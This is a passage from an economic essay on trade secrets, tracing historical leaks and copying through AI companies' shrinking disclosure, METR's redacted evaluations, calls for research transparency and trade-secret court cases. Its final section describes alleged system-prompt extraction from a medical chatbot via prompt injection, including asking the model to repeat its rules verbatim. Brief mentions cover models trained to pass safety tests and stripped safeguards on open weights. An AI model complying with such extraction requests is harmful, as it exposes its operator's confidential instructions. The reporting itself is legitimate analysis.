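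They compared narrow fields of organic chemistry, such as particular families of dyes, before and after the licences. Of 7,248 such fields, 336 received at least one licence. American inventors then obtained about 0.15 more patents a year per field in those fields than in the others, an increase of nearly 25 percent over the average of 0.62. The paper's summary estimate is 20 percent. French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no such gain in the same fields, which suggests that the fields were not simply becoming more promising for everyone. Firms may still have picked licences in fields where they expected demand, but when Moser and Voena corrected for this by counting the patents that firms could have licensed, the estimated effect was larger.

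The full effect took eight or nine years to appear. In the 1930s the licensed fields produced nearly 60 percent more American patents than they otherwise would have. Moser and Voena suggest that firms first had to learn to make the German products before they could improve on them. A 1923 court case showed that even Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, could not make a gout drug by following a confiscated patent. At the chemical company Du Pont, patents licensed to the firm itself raised its later patenting about four times as much as patents licensed to other firms, which fits the idea that firms learned mainly by making things.

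*Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) found that invention in Germany rose by 28 percent in the fields where the US government had seized and licensed German patents. The new competition may have pushed German inventors to invent more. The study covers patents on organic chemicals, not ammonia, and offers little evidence about firms that lose a secret, because the patents were public before the government seized them. The results do show that firms could have the legal right to copy a chemical years before they were able to make it.

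### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which somebody had to deliver safely. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in an internal report that sharing a secret key was unnecessary in principle. The receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different key for unlocking them. Ellis could not find a mathematical operation that would make this work.

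In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a way to encrypt messages with a key that could be made public. The key is the product of two large prime numbers. Multiplying the primes is easy, but working them out from the product is extremely hard, so only someone who knows them can unlock the messages. Another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, soon worked out a related way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

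GCHQ told almost nobody outside allied intelligence, but its secrecy was effective for only a few years. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public keys and a key-agreement method equivalent to Williamson's. The following year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a more general form of Cocks's method, now called RSA. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had separately reached a weaker version of the public-key idea in 1974. None of them knew about the British work, so they had stolen nothing from GCHQ. Its precautions could not slow down people working on the same problem.

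MIT applied for an American patent on RSA in 1977 and received it in 1983. Cocks's earlier discovery did not block the patent because it was secret. The MIT team had described the method publicly before applying, which ruled out patents in most other countries, but American law gave inventors a year after disclosure to apply. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman founded a company, RSA Data Security, to sell the technology. GCHQ earned no money from the discovery and seems to have made little use of its lead, partly because the method was too slow for the computers of the time. It acknowledged the work publicly in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

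### RC4

Rivest designed another cipher, RC4, in 1987, and RSA Data Security kept it as a trade secret. RC4 is a stream cipher, which uses a key to produce a long run of apparently random numbers and combines them with the message. The program shuffles a list of 256 numbers, then swaps two of them each time it chooses an output, and is simple enough for a programmer to memorise. The company sold RC4 inside software that other firms built into their products, so many customers had the machine code but not the source code.

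In September 1994 somebody anonymously posted code for RC4, RSA Data Security's secret cipher, to a cryptography mailing list, and it soon spread to a public discussion group. Owners of licensed RC4 software compared it with the posted code, using the same keys, and got the same output. The company called the posting a violation of its trade secret, but it could not retrieve the copies. It never became publicly clear whether the person had leaked the source code or taken apart a licensed program. That would matter in any lawsuit, but programmers could use the algorithm either way. Some avoided the company's trademark by calling their versions "alleged RC4" or ARCFOUR.

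RC4 stayed secret for seven years, longer than GCHQ's public-key methods did. Few people outside the company had a reason to invent exactly this cipher, because a rival could use any of many designs that would do the same job. Researchers looking for public-key methods, by contrast, had few good options to find.

The company stayed in business after the leak. Its American patent on RSA ran until 2000, so customers who wanted public-key cryptography still needed a licence. Hancock's firm was similarly protected when the masticator became known, because Macintosh's patent covered the cloth its competitors most wanted to make.

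Publication also let outsiders test RC4, and they found flaws. In 2001 researchers showed how to exploit the way an early security system for wireless networks used RC4, and attackers could soon recover a network's key. In 2015 the body that sets internet standards banned the cipher from secure web connections. A firm that buys a secret algorithm has to trust the seller's opinion of its quality, because an algorithm's quality is much harder to check than the strength of a steel pipe.

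### Karmarkar's method

In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar, a mathematician at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, published a new way to solve linear programming problems, which involve finding the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to assign an airline's aircraft and crews to its flights. The standard simplex method treats the possible plans as a many-sided solid and moves along its edges from corner to corner, while Karmarkar's method moves through the inside. He proved that its running time grows only moderately as problems get larger, whereas the simplex method can in theory take extremely long.

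Bell Laboratories announced that the method could be dozens of times faster than simplex on large problems. It published the mathematics but not its program or test problems. Other researchers wrote their own programs from the paper, and at first many of these ran no faster than simplex. Most of the running time goes to solving large systems of equations at each step, so the speed depends on how the program solves them.

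In 1986 five researchers, most of them at Stanford, showed that Karmarkar's linear programming method was mathematically equivalent to a barrier method, a type of technique developed in the 1950s and 1960s. Outsiders could therefore draw on decades of published work to write their own programs. Researchers also discovered that the Soviet mathematician I. I. Dikin had published a simpler, related method in 1967. By the early 1990s competitors were selling fast programs based on these ideas.

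In 1988 AT&T received a patent and offered KORBX, a combined computer and program, for $8.9 million. It sold few. Publishing the theory had attracted many capable researchers to the problem, and withholding the program gave AT&T only a few years' lead. The company might have earned more from the details if it had kept the whole method secret, but the older published work suggests that others could have discovered it.

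### Recipes, code and know-how

| Case | How long it stayed secret | How outsiders learned it | What copying then took | What the owner gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock's masticator | 12 to 13 years | A workman talked | A simple machine | A growing business, with patents on related products |
| Madder red | Centuries | Spies, hired dyers, publication | Skilled workers, strong yarn and decades of practice | No single owner, but buyers paid a higher price |
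| BASF's ammonia | About 8 years before a commercial American plant ran | Patents, plant visits, catalyst samples | A failed 13-million-dollar plant, then years of development | A long lead, though rival processes took customers |
| GCHQ's public keys | About 6 years for the idea, 2 to 4 for the methods | Independent research | A published paper and a computer | No income |
| RC4 | 7 years | An anonymous posting | Minutes of copying | Licence income, and a patent on a related product |
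| Karmarkar's details | A few years | Independent research | Several groups' programming work | A patent and few sales |

Disclosure of the chemical secrets took effect gradually, because a dyer with the 1765 instructions or an engineer with BASF's patents still needed skill, pure materials and expensive equipment. When outside researchers published the methods GCHQ had kept secret, or RC4 appeared online, a competent programmer could use the whole method almost at once.

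How quickly others could copy these methods is better predicted by how much they still had to learn and build after reading a description than by whether the method was industrial or software. Hancock's masticator was an industrial machine, but a workman could explain it in a few sentences, and it spread quickly once he did. Karmarkar's algorithm was published, but it needed a good deal of unwritten engineering before it ran fast, so readers could not catch up immediately. Recent attempts by AI models to reproduce a published training method failed for a similar reason.

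Secrecy did not prevent independent discovery. GCHQ lost its lead to American cryptographers who learned nothing from it, and Casale competed with BASF by using a different process. Know-how protects against such rivals only if they must acquire it too. Ammonia makers had to build costly high-pressure plants of their own, but the cryptographers needed little more than paper, computers and a good idea.

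### Secrets that never came out

Famous cases are a biased sample, because historians mostly hear about secrets that somebody leaked, rediscovered or decided to reveal. Coca-Cola is unusual in advertising that it has a secret formula. A catalyst recipe that a company used for forty years and then abandoned may not appear in any book. Travis notes that many industrial archives disappeared in fires and explosions, or when merged companies threw out old papers, and that Du Pont's records of its technical progress with ammonia are mostly missing.

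This bias can be large. Suppose firms hold 100 secrets, half with a 25 percent annual risk of getting out and half with a 2 percent risk, both treated as continuous rates as in the earlier worked example. After 20 years, nearly all 50 fragile secrets and 16 or 17 of the durable ones are public. Someone who studies only the public cases would conclude that about three-quarters of all secrets are fragile, when the true share is half. They would also underestimate how long durable secrets last, because the longest-lasting ones have not yet come out.

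The same bias affects algorithms, perhaps more strongly. A trading firm or a search company can run an algorithm on its own computers for years and replace it without telling anyone, and there is no factory for visitors to inspect. Public-key cryptography would look like a purely American discovery of the 1970s if GCHQ had not disclosed its earlier work in 1997.

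## What AI companies publish and what they withhold

Researchers can count the papers and models that AI companies release, but they can't count secrets that never come out. In 2026, outside evaluators began to describe some of what the companies had withheld. The American companies with the best models have disclosed less about them since about 2022, while several Chinese companies let anyone download their models.

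### Papers from AI start-ups

In July 2026 John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how well science works, and his colleagues posted a count of papers by AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than a billion dollars. 许 (2026) reports the main results in a Chinese news article, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"). The team looked at all 317 such companies that existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted a journal article, conference paper, review or preprint only if a company researcher was its first or corresponding author, which suggests that the company did a substantial part of the work. They found 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints, 2,077 in total.

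More than half of the companies had no qualifying papers. The top 5 percent, or about 16 companies, received more than 90 percent of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40 percent. Even at OpenAI, only eight of about 4,500 employees had published five or more of the qualifying papers. All the companies together accounted for about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025.

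Ioannidis worries that nobody can check claims that never reach the scientific literature. In 2015 he pointed out that Theranos, a celebrated blood-testing start-up, had almost no peer-reviewed research behind it, and the company later turned out to be a fraud.

The study's count misses much of what AI companies release. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, says that start-ups move too fast for peer review, which can take months or years. They instead announce models in blog posts and technical reports, sometimes with code or data, which the study did not track. The study also leaves out Google and Meta, which are not private start-ups, although Google published the most influential paper in the field. Ghosh thinks it matters little whether a company publishes a result in a journal or on a blog, as long as it releases enough code, data or weights for others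 to check the result and build on it.

A company that publishes no papers isn't necessarily keeping secrets. Some of the 317 probably adapt other developers' models for a particular trade and do little publishable research. A total for 1998 to 2025 also can't show whether companies now publish more or less than they used to.

Start-ups in other fields also publish little. According to the trade news site Healthcare Dive, an earlier Stanford analysis found that 22 of 47 health care unicorns had no highly cited medical papers. The AI companies seem to publish less, since having a highly cited paper is a harder test than having any paper. But the AI study counted only papers led by company staff, so a direct comparison is risky.

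Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, uses patents to explain the low numbers. A drug company can publish a finding and still hold a patent on it, whereas an AI company usually gains little by disclosing a technical advance. This fits the surveys, in which drug makers rated patents highly and software companies mostly avoided them.

### From open papers to closed models

AI research used to be more open than research in most industries. The MIT Sloan School of Management reports that the number of published papers with industry co-authors has nearly doubled since 2000. In the 2010s, large technology companies hired academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing (Albergotti, 2024, *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*). Their results then returned to the universities as papers.

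The standard example is *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper in which Google researchers described the transformer. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, and most of Google's other competitors built theirs on it too. Google patented some aspects of the technique. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, calls the paper a classic cautionary tale because nobody pays Google to use the transformer. Albergotti considers its publication a success because the idea spread widely and sped up the whole field. Both can be right, since society gained far more from the transformer than Google did, as Arrow would have expected.

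AI companies became more secretive after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and showed how much money a language model could make. Albergotti reports that by February 2024, leading AI companies were asking employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. When he asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Google had said little about how its Gemini models worked, and OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit research laboratory, released very little about its most advanced work.

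Daniel Zhang, who works on policy at Stanford and helped set up the transparency index described below, told Albergotti that large technology companies still published many papers but were less likely to reveal how their best models worked. Counting papers would therefore miss most of the change. Anthropic said it would publish all of its safety research, but it held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons.

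This probably happened so quickly because the secrets became more valuable. A change in the ease of copying is a poor explanation, because a programmer could copy a published algorithm as easily in 2017 as in 2023. In the earlier worked example, publishing a server algorithm that earned 10 million dollars a year required side benefits of 23.7 million. The required amount grows in proportion to the profit, so a result that earned 1 billion a year would need side benefits of about 2.4 billion. A good reputation among researchers is one such benefit, but it doesn't become a hundred times more valuable when a company starts selling a chatbot.

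The hiring benefit of publishing may also have shrunk. A company that forbids publication loses recruits to competitors that allow it, but that loss shrinks as more competitors adopt the same policy, because researchers have fewer places to go.

Much of the harm falls on other researchers. Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the AI start-up Imbue, told Albergotti that the new secrecy had hindered academic work, and that the most successful AI companies were building on ideas from Google or universities. As an older example of outsiders developing a company's idea, Albergotti cites RISC, a simpler kind of computer processor that IBM conceived in 1975 but had no business use for. Researchers at Berkeley learned of it five years later and developed it with government money, and processors of this kind now run nearly every smartphone.

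Universities might work around secrecy more easily if AI research could be divided the way drug research is. According to MIT Sloan, academics can identify drug targets at a reasonable cost and leave the clinical trials to companies. AI researchers can't easily work separately on one part of a large model, because new functions have to build on the whole existing model, so an academic who has neither the model nor a description of it has little to start from.

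### The transparency index

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score AI companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their flagship models, including training data, risks and economic impact. The average score on their Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

The researchers changed the criteria in 2025, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. They also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all of which scored in the bottom half. Midjourney and xAI got 14 points each. If the other two got about 30 each, the other nine companies averaged 48, and adding the four accounts for nearly half of the fall in the average.

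Rankings are more reliable here because all the companies faced the same criteria in any one year. Of the six companies the researchers scored in every edition, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but by 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second-to-last. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 within a year. In 2024, Albergotti had called Meta the lone outlier because it published its research and partly opened its Llama models, but it released no technical report for Llama 4. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers asked about its earlier public commitments.

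The scores ranged from 14 to 95, which Stanford HAI takes as a sign that transparency depends mainly on each company's priorities, not on industry-wide incentives. Incentives may still explain part of the range. IBM, which scored 95, was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. AI21 Labs ranked first among the six companies with a full record. Neither company sells a leading model, so they have little competitive advantage to lose by explaining how their models work.

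Almost all of the 13 companies withheld what data they trained on, how much computing they used, how customers use their models, and how that use affects society. Ten of them disclosed nothing about their energy use, carbon emissions or water use.

Developers that release their models' weights may still disclose little else. They score higher on transparency on average, but Stanford HAI calls three of the most influential, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, quite opaque. A developer can let anyone run its model while keeping the training data secret, much as a chemical company can sell a product without explaining how to make it.

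### Why Chinese developers release their weights

Chinese developers now make many of the strongest open-weight models. Alibaba released more than 100 Qwen 2.5 models in 2024, and the start-ups Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) moved from mixed strategies to more open ones. Some Chinese developers also publish technical detail that American companies withhold. DeepSeek, for example, disclosed the computing cost of its V3 model's final training run and how well smaller models performed after training on its R1 model's outputs.

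Government policy is part of the reason. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that Chinese policy documents link openness to three aims: attracting developers and firms to shared tools, establishing common technical standards, and depending less on foreign-controlled technology. China's plan for 2021 to 2025 made open source part of national digital strategy, and at a conference in Shanghai in 2026, President Xi Jinping called for more open-source development.

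American export controls may have strengthened these motives. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company that cannot count on foreign chips or models has more use for software that it can run and change itself. To test this, Jin and colleagues counted forks, the copies of a code project that programmers make in order to modify it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States.

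The Chinese increase is about twelve times the American one, but it is only one extra fork per project every seven weeks. The comparison covers what programmers did, so it can't show why companies chose to release their models. Jin and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with a response to the controls but do not say that the controls caused it. Both governments had also encouraged open-source AI before the strictest controls, so the controls can't be the whole explanation.

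Companies also have commercial reasons to release model weights, since others then improve the models for free. Jin and colleagues compared official releases with versions that outsiders had adapted from them. In every size class, the best adapted versions matched or beat the originals on standard tests, and the advantage was largest for small models. Alibaba also rents out computing power, so it can earn money when more people run its models.

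The economic models suggest another reason. A secret that rivals would soon match is worth little, and a company a few months behind the leaders has less to hide than they do. Xu and colleagues likewise expect the most openness from developers that do not expect to keep their customers. The developer in their model earns its money from a licence fee, however, and someone who downloads weights may pay nothing, so the model only partly fits the release of weights. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before it released the weights, which suggests it valued only a short head start.

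Chinese models are widely used, though not always visibly. American researchers, Chinese researchers and researchers at American companies all work with them at similar rates. Yet American patents often mention ChatGPT, Claude and Llama but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers leave out the Chinese names for political and regulatory reasons. If so, patent records understate how much American companies gain from other developers' openness.

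### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping information from the public: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Companies often give both reasons together, but the two do not apply equally to every kind of information.

| Information | Use to a competitor | Use to someone planning harm |
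|---|---|---|
| A training method that saves computing | High | Low, unless they can train a large model |
| Total computing used in training | Some, as a guide to how good the methods are | Very little |
| Energy and water use | A little, as a clue to the computing used | None |
| Ways around a model's safeguards | Low | High |
| Weights of a capable model | High | High, because users can remove the safeguards |

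The safety argument for withholding is strongest for model weights. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher whom Albergotti quotes, argues that sophisticated attackers can download an open model, disable its safety features and build their own version for many kinds of abuse. The company that released the model can't recall the copies.

Safety is a much weaker explanation for what most companies in the transparency index withhold. Figures on computing and energy use would help competitors a little, but they would hardly help criminals. Companies may also withhold some figures because they are embarrassing. Energy use might be one example, since data centres are straining the electricity grid. In 2024 Anthropic itself cited competition as its reason for withholding capability research.

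A training method is harder to classify, because a company may fear that publishing it would speed up AI development across the industry. Bostrom argued that openness could leave the leading developers too close together to delay for safety. A company that gives this reason for secrecy may be concerned about both the public and its own lead. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks that published and secret research can each speed the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems.

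### What OpenAI showed and Anthropic removed

Two events in November 2026 tested these motives. OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, which companies usually keep to themselves. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next piece a probability pᵢ each time, the loss over N pieces is

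L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

A perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI reported the scores of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability the models gave the correct piece rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year after it.

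In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), explained why the company shared its perplexity figures. He acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He proposed that developers use the same measure to compare their progress. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the disclosure great and rare transparency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for sharing the record even though doing so put it at a real disadvantage.

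The disclosure probably hurt OpenAI less than publishing a method would have. Competitors learned that something began to work very well around February 2026, but not what it was. Even that could help them, since other laboratories worked harder on reasoning models after o1 showed that they were possible. Competitors can't run their own models on the same test, because the code is private to OpenAI. This protects OpenAI, but developers would need a common body of text before they could compare their models' losses as Pachocki hopes.

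OpenAI's choice also resembles the one Anton and Yao describe, in which an innovator reveals enough to show its strength and keeps the method secret. Pachocki's stated reason may well be sincere, and the disclosure may also help OpenAI with investors and recruits. The next few years should help to distinguish these explanations, because a company that publishes to support common safety rules should keep publishing when its curve flattens or a rival pulls ahead.

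Anthropic gave METR staff wide access to its internal information but kept the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information.

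The redactions matter more because the evidence is ambiguous. METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Outsiders can read METR's judgement that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but they can't interpret the redacted evidence themselves.

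Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a research group called the AI Futures Project, thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI chose one curve to publish, while Anthropic let outsiders study a great deal of material and report conclusions it might not have chosen.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but it thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, sets out how the wording of the two versions differed. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central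 estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The two versions are consistent, but the public one left out the uncertainty. Protecting a method does not explain the omission well, because a reader could not work out from a single figure how Anthropic achieved the speed-up.

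### Who controls an evaluator's report

Outside evaluators, like departing employees, can take a company's secrets to a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them might pass information to rivals. Negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

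The reported demands seemed to conflict with the companies' earlier announcements. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

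The review terms changed during the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers when it did so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

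The contrast between these two reviews supports Anthropic's stated reason. Anthropic removed a great deal from the review of how it was speeding up its research, which could help competitors, but nothing from the review of whether its models might misbehave, which could embarrass it. However, Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight, so it may have contained little to remove.

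No contract can fully separate trade secrets from evidence about risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information a laboratory considers crucial property can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model, which leads to arguments and redactions. For instance, if a new training method makes a model both more capable and harder to supervise, an evaluator can't explain the danger without describing the method.

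### The case for total research transparency

In 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed *Plan A*, an arms control agreement under which the United States and China would regulate advanced AI together. Everyone could see anything that one AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design, and anyone could run the experiments that company researchers can run. Model weights and customers' data would stay protected.

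Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, defends total research transparency in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), drawing partly on her experience of assessing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The evaluators had to decide in advance what they wanted to argue and write questions with an obvious link to the risk that a model would escape control. They could ask about a specific worry, such as whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but they could not make an open request like "describe your training process in detail", which might have revealed a danger that nobody had thought of.

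The companies' lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the information. When Cotra and her colleagues could talk to more people, new considerations came up immediately. She argues that scientists could have had that discussion from the first day if everything had been public.

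Enforcement would also be easier because outsiders could see whether a company was breaking the spirit of a principle, so regulators would not need to write a rule for every case. Researchers at competing companies would be especially good at noticing this and would have reason to speak up. Cotra adds that a company would find it much harder to hide a loyalty to itself in a system that governments or armies depend on.

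Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, extends the argument to auditors. Accountants can check a company's books because their profession has agreed how to keep them. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the tests that exist. Researchers have to work out a standard before anyone can verify that a company meets it, and she thinks they can't do this from judgements that nobody else can examine.

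Cotra acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the most powerful companies in the world to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system of outside auditors, although she thinks this would make it harder to know whether people can trust AI systems.

The economic objection, which goes back to Arrow, is that a company has little reason to pay for research if every discovery is immediately free to everyone. Supporters of *Plan A* could answer that slower progress is part of the purpose, and that each company would also see everything its competitors found. Friedman and colleagues thought the members of an industry might accept reverse engineering on similar terms. That bargain is easiest to accept for companies that are about equally advanced. A company with a long lead would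 give away much more than it received, so it has good reason to prefer auditors who keep its secrets.

The other difficulty would be cheating, since each company would be tempted to hold back its own improvements, as in Gambardella and Hall's model of sharing. An AI company could hide a training method that fits in a few sentences more easily than a chemical company could hide a plant. Inspectors would have to see the company's experiments as well as its reports, so *Plan A* calls for access to everything a researcher can see.

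## Court cases and disclosure laws

A secret's value depends partly on which ways of learning it are illegal. American judges worked out the main rules in disputes over chemical plants, and lawyers now argue about how those rules apply to AI models that answer questions over the internet.

### Crystals and an aeroplane

In 1949 Harshaw Chemical began research on synthetic crystals that detect radiation. Its early crystals were less than two inches across. By 1966 it had spent 17 years and more than 1 million dollars, and it could grow a 17-inch crystal, which nobody else had done. Several employees who had signed confidentiality agreements then founded or joined a competitor, Bicron, which opened in August 1969 and had its own 17-inch crystal eight months later, in April 1970.

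A trial court barred former Harshaw employees from using 20 of the 40 techniques that the company claimed as secrets. An appeals court agreed that the employees had taken secrets but ruled that Ohio could not protect those secrets. Harshaw had used the processes commercially for more than a year, so it could no longer patent them, and the judges thought a state should not protect what federal patent law would not. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that trade secret law forbids theft and breach of confidence but allows independent invention and reverse engineering. WIPO reproduces his opinion in its collection of judgments.

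Burger then had to show that this protection does not defeat the purpose of patents, which is to get inventors to disclose. He divided inventions into three groups. If the owner knows that an invention does not qualify for a patent, abolishing trade secret law would bring no extra disclosure. If the owner is unsure, abolition would lead some owners to apply, and the patent office would grant some patents that it should have refused. If the invention clearly qualifies, Burger thought the chance that the owner would rely on secrecy instead was "remote indeed", because trade secret law gives weaker protection than a patent.

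The evidence contradicts that last step. Managers have told survey researchers for decades that secrecy protects processes better than patents do, and patent applications fell when states strengthened their trade secret laws. Justice Thurgood Marshall doubted the point in 1974 and thought Harshaw's process might be a counterexample. He voted with the majority because Congress had long known about state trade secret laws and left them alone. IPWatchdog's *Back When the Supreme Court Got It Right On IP* (2024) also approves of the result but not of the main argument. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, objected that a patent would have lasted 17 years while the order against Harshaw's former employees could last forever. He would have let Harshaw collect damages but not stop them from using the process.

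Some ways of learning a secret are neither ordinary theft nor honest study. The leading example is *E.I. duPont deNemours & Company, Inc. v. Rolfe Christopher et al* (1970), decided by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. In March 1969, two photographers took 16 aerial pictures of a Du Pont site in Beaumont for a client they refused to name. Du Pont was building a plant there to make methanol by a secret, unpatented process. Parts of the equipment were still exposed from above, and Du Pont said a skilled person could work out the process from the pictures. The photographers answered that they had flown in public airspace, had not trespassed and had broken no promise.

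The judges ruled that the flight was improper anyway. They held that a competitor may not avoid the work of research or reverse engineering by taking a process from an owner who is guarding it with reasonable care. The judges expected owners to put up ordinary fences and roofs, but thought that roofing over Du Pont's building site would be an enormous expense to prevent "a school boy's trick". They decided only that Du Pont had a valid claim and sent the case back for trial.

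Under the ruling, a chemical company does not have to spend heavily to guard against unusual forms of spying. But the standard changes with technology, so better tools for copying can remove legal protection as well as practical protection. Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026) notes that online maps have since made some once-hidden information too easy to find to count as a trade secret. Avery Williams, a lawyer quoted in the article, thinks an owner would struggle to claim a secret that a man in his basement could recreate with Claude, but distinguishes this from one recreated by a team of scientists using a specially adapted model.

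### Employees who leave

Bicron's founders carried much of what they knew in their heads, but Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took files. In 2022 and 2023 he copied confidential material into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to run the supercomputers that train its AI models. Ding was also involved with start-ups in China, one of which he had founded. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of trade secret theft.

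Taking Google's secrets left a record of uploads because they filled thousands of pages, but an idea that a researcher can explain in a few sentences leaves no such record. Elon Musk's AI company xAI had this problem when it accused OpenAI of poaching its staff to get its secrets, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI tried again and lost in June, this time without leave to amend its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she distinguished asking a new hire to talk about past work from encouraging theft.

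A trade secret owner who can prove that someone took a file may still be unable to prove that a competitor used it. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, points out that even the heads of leading AI companies cannot fully explain how particular inputs shape a model's behaviour. A plaintiff is therefore unlikely to be able to show how one stolen document affected a model.

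### A medical chatbot's hidden instructions

OpenEvidence runs a chatbot that answers medical questions. Members of the public may ask two questions a week, and licensed professionals may ask as many as they like. The chatbot's system prompt contains instructions, hidden from users, for how the model should respond. In February 2025 OpenEvidence sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, for allegedly posing as a medical provider and using "prompt injection" to extract the chatbot's secrets. Prompt injection means wording a question so that the model ignores its safeguards. In June OpenEvidence brought similar suits against Doximity and Veracity Health.

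According to the law firm Steptoe, the questions in the Doximity case included one about whether an antibiotic belonged to a certain chemical family, followed by a request for the prompt, and an instruction to the model to repeat its rules verbatim. Doximity admitted that it had caused questions about the system prompt to be submitted, but argued that the prompt was not a secret if the public could get it by asking.

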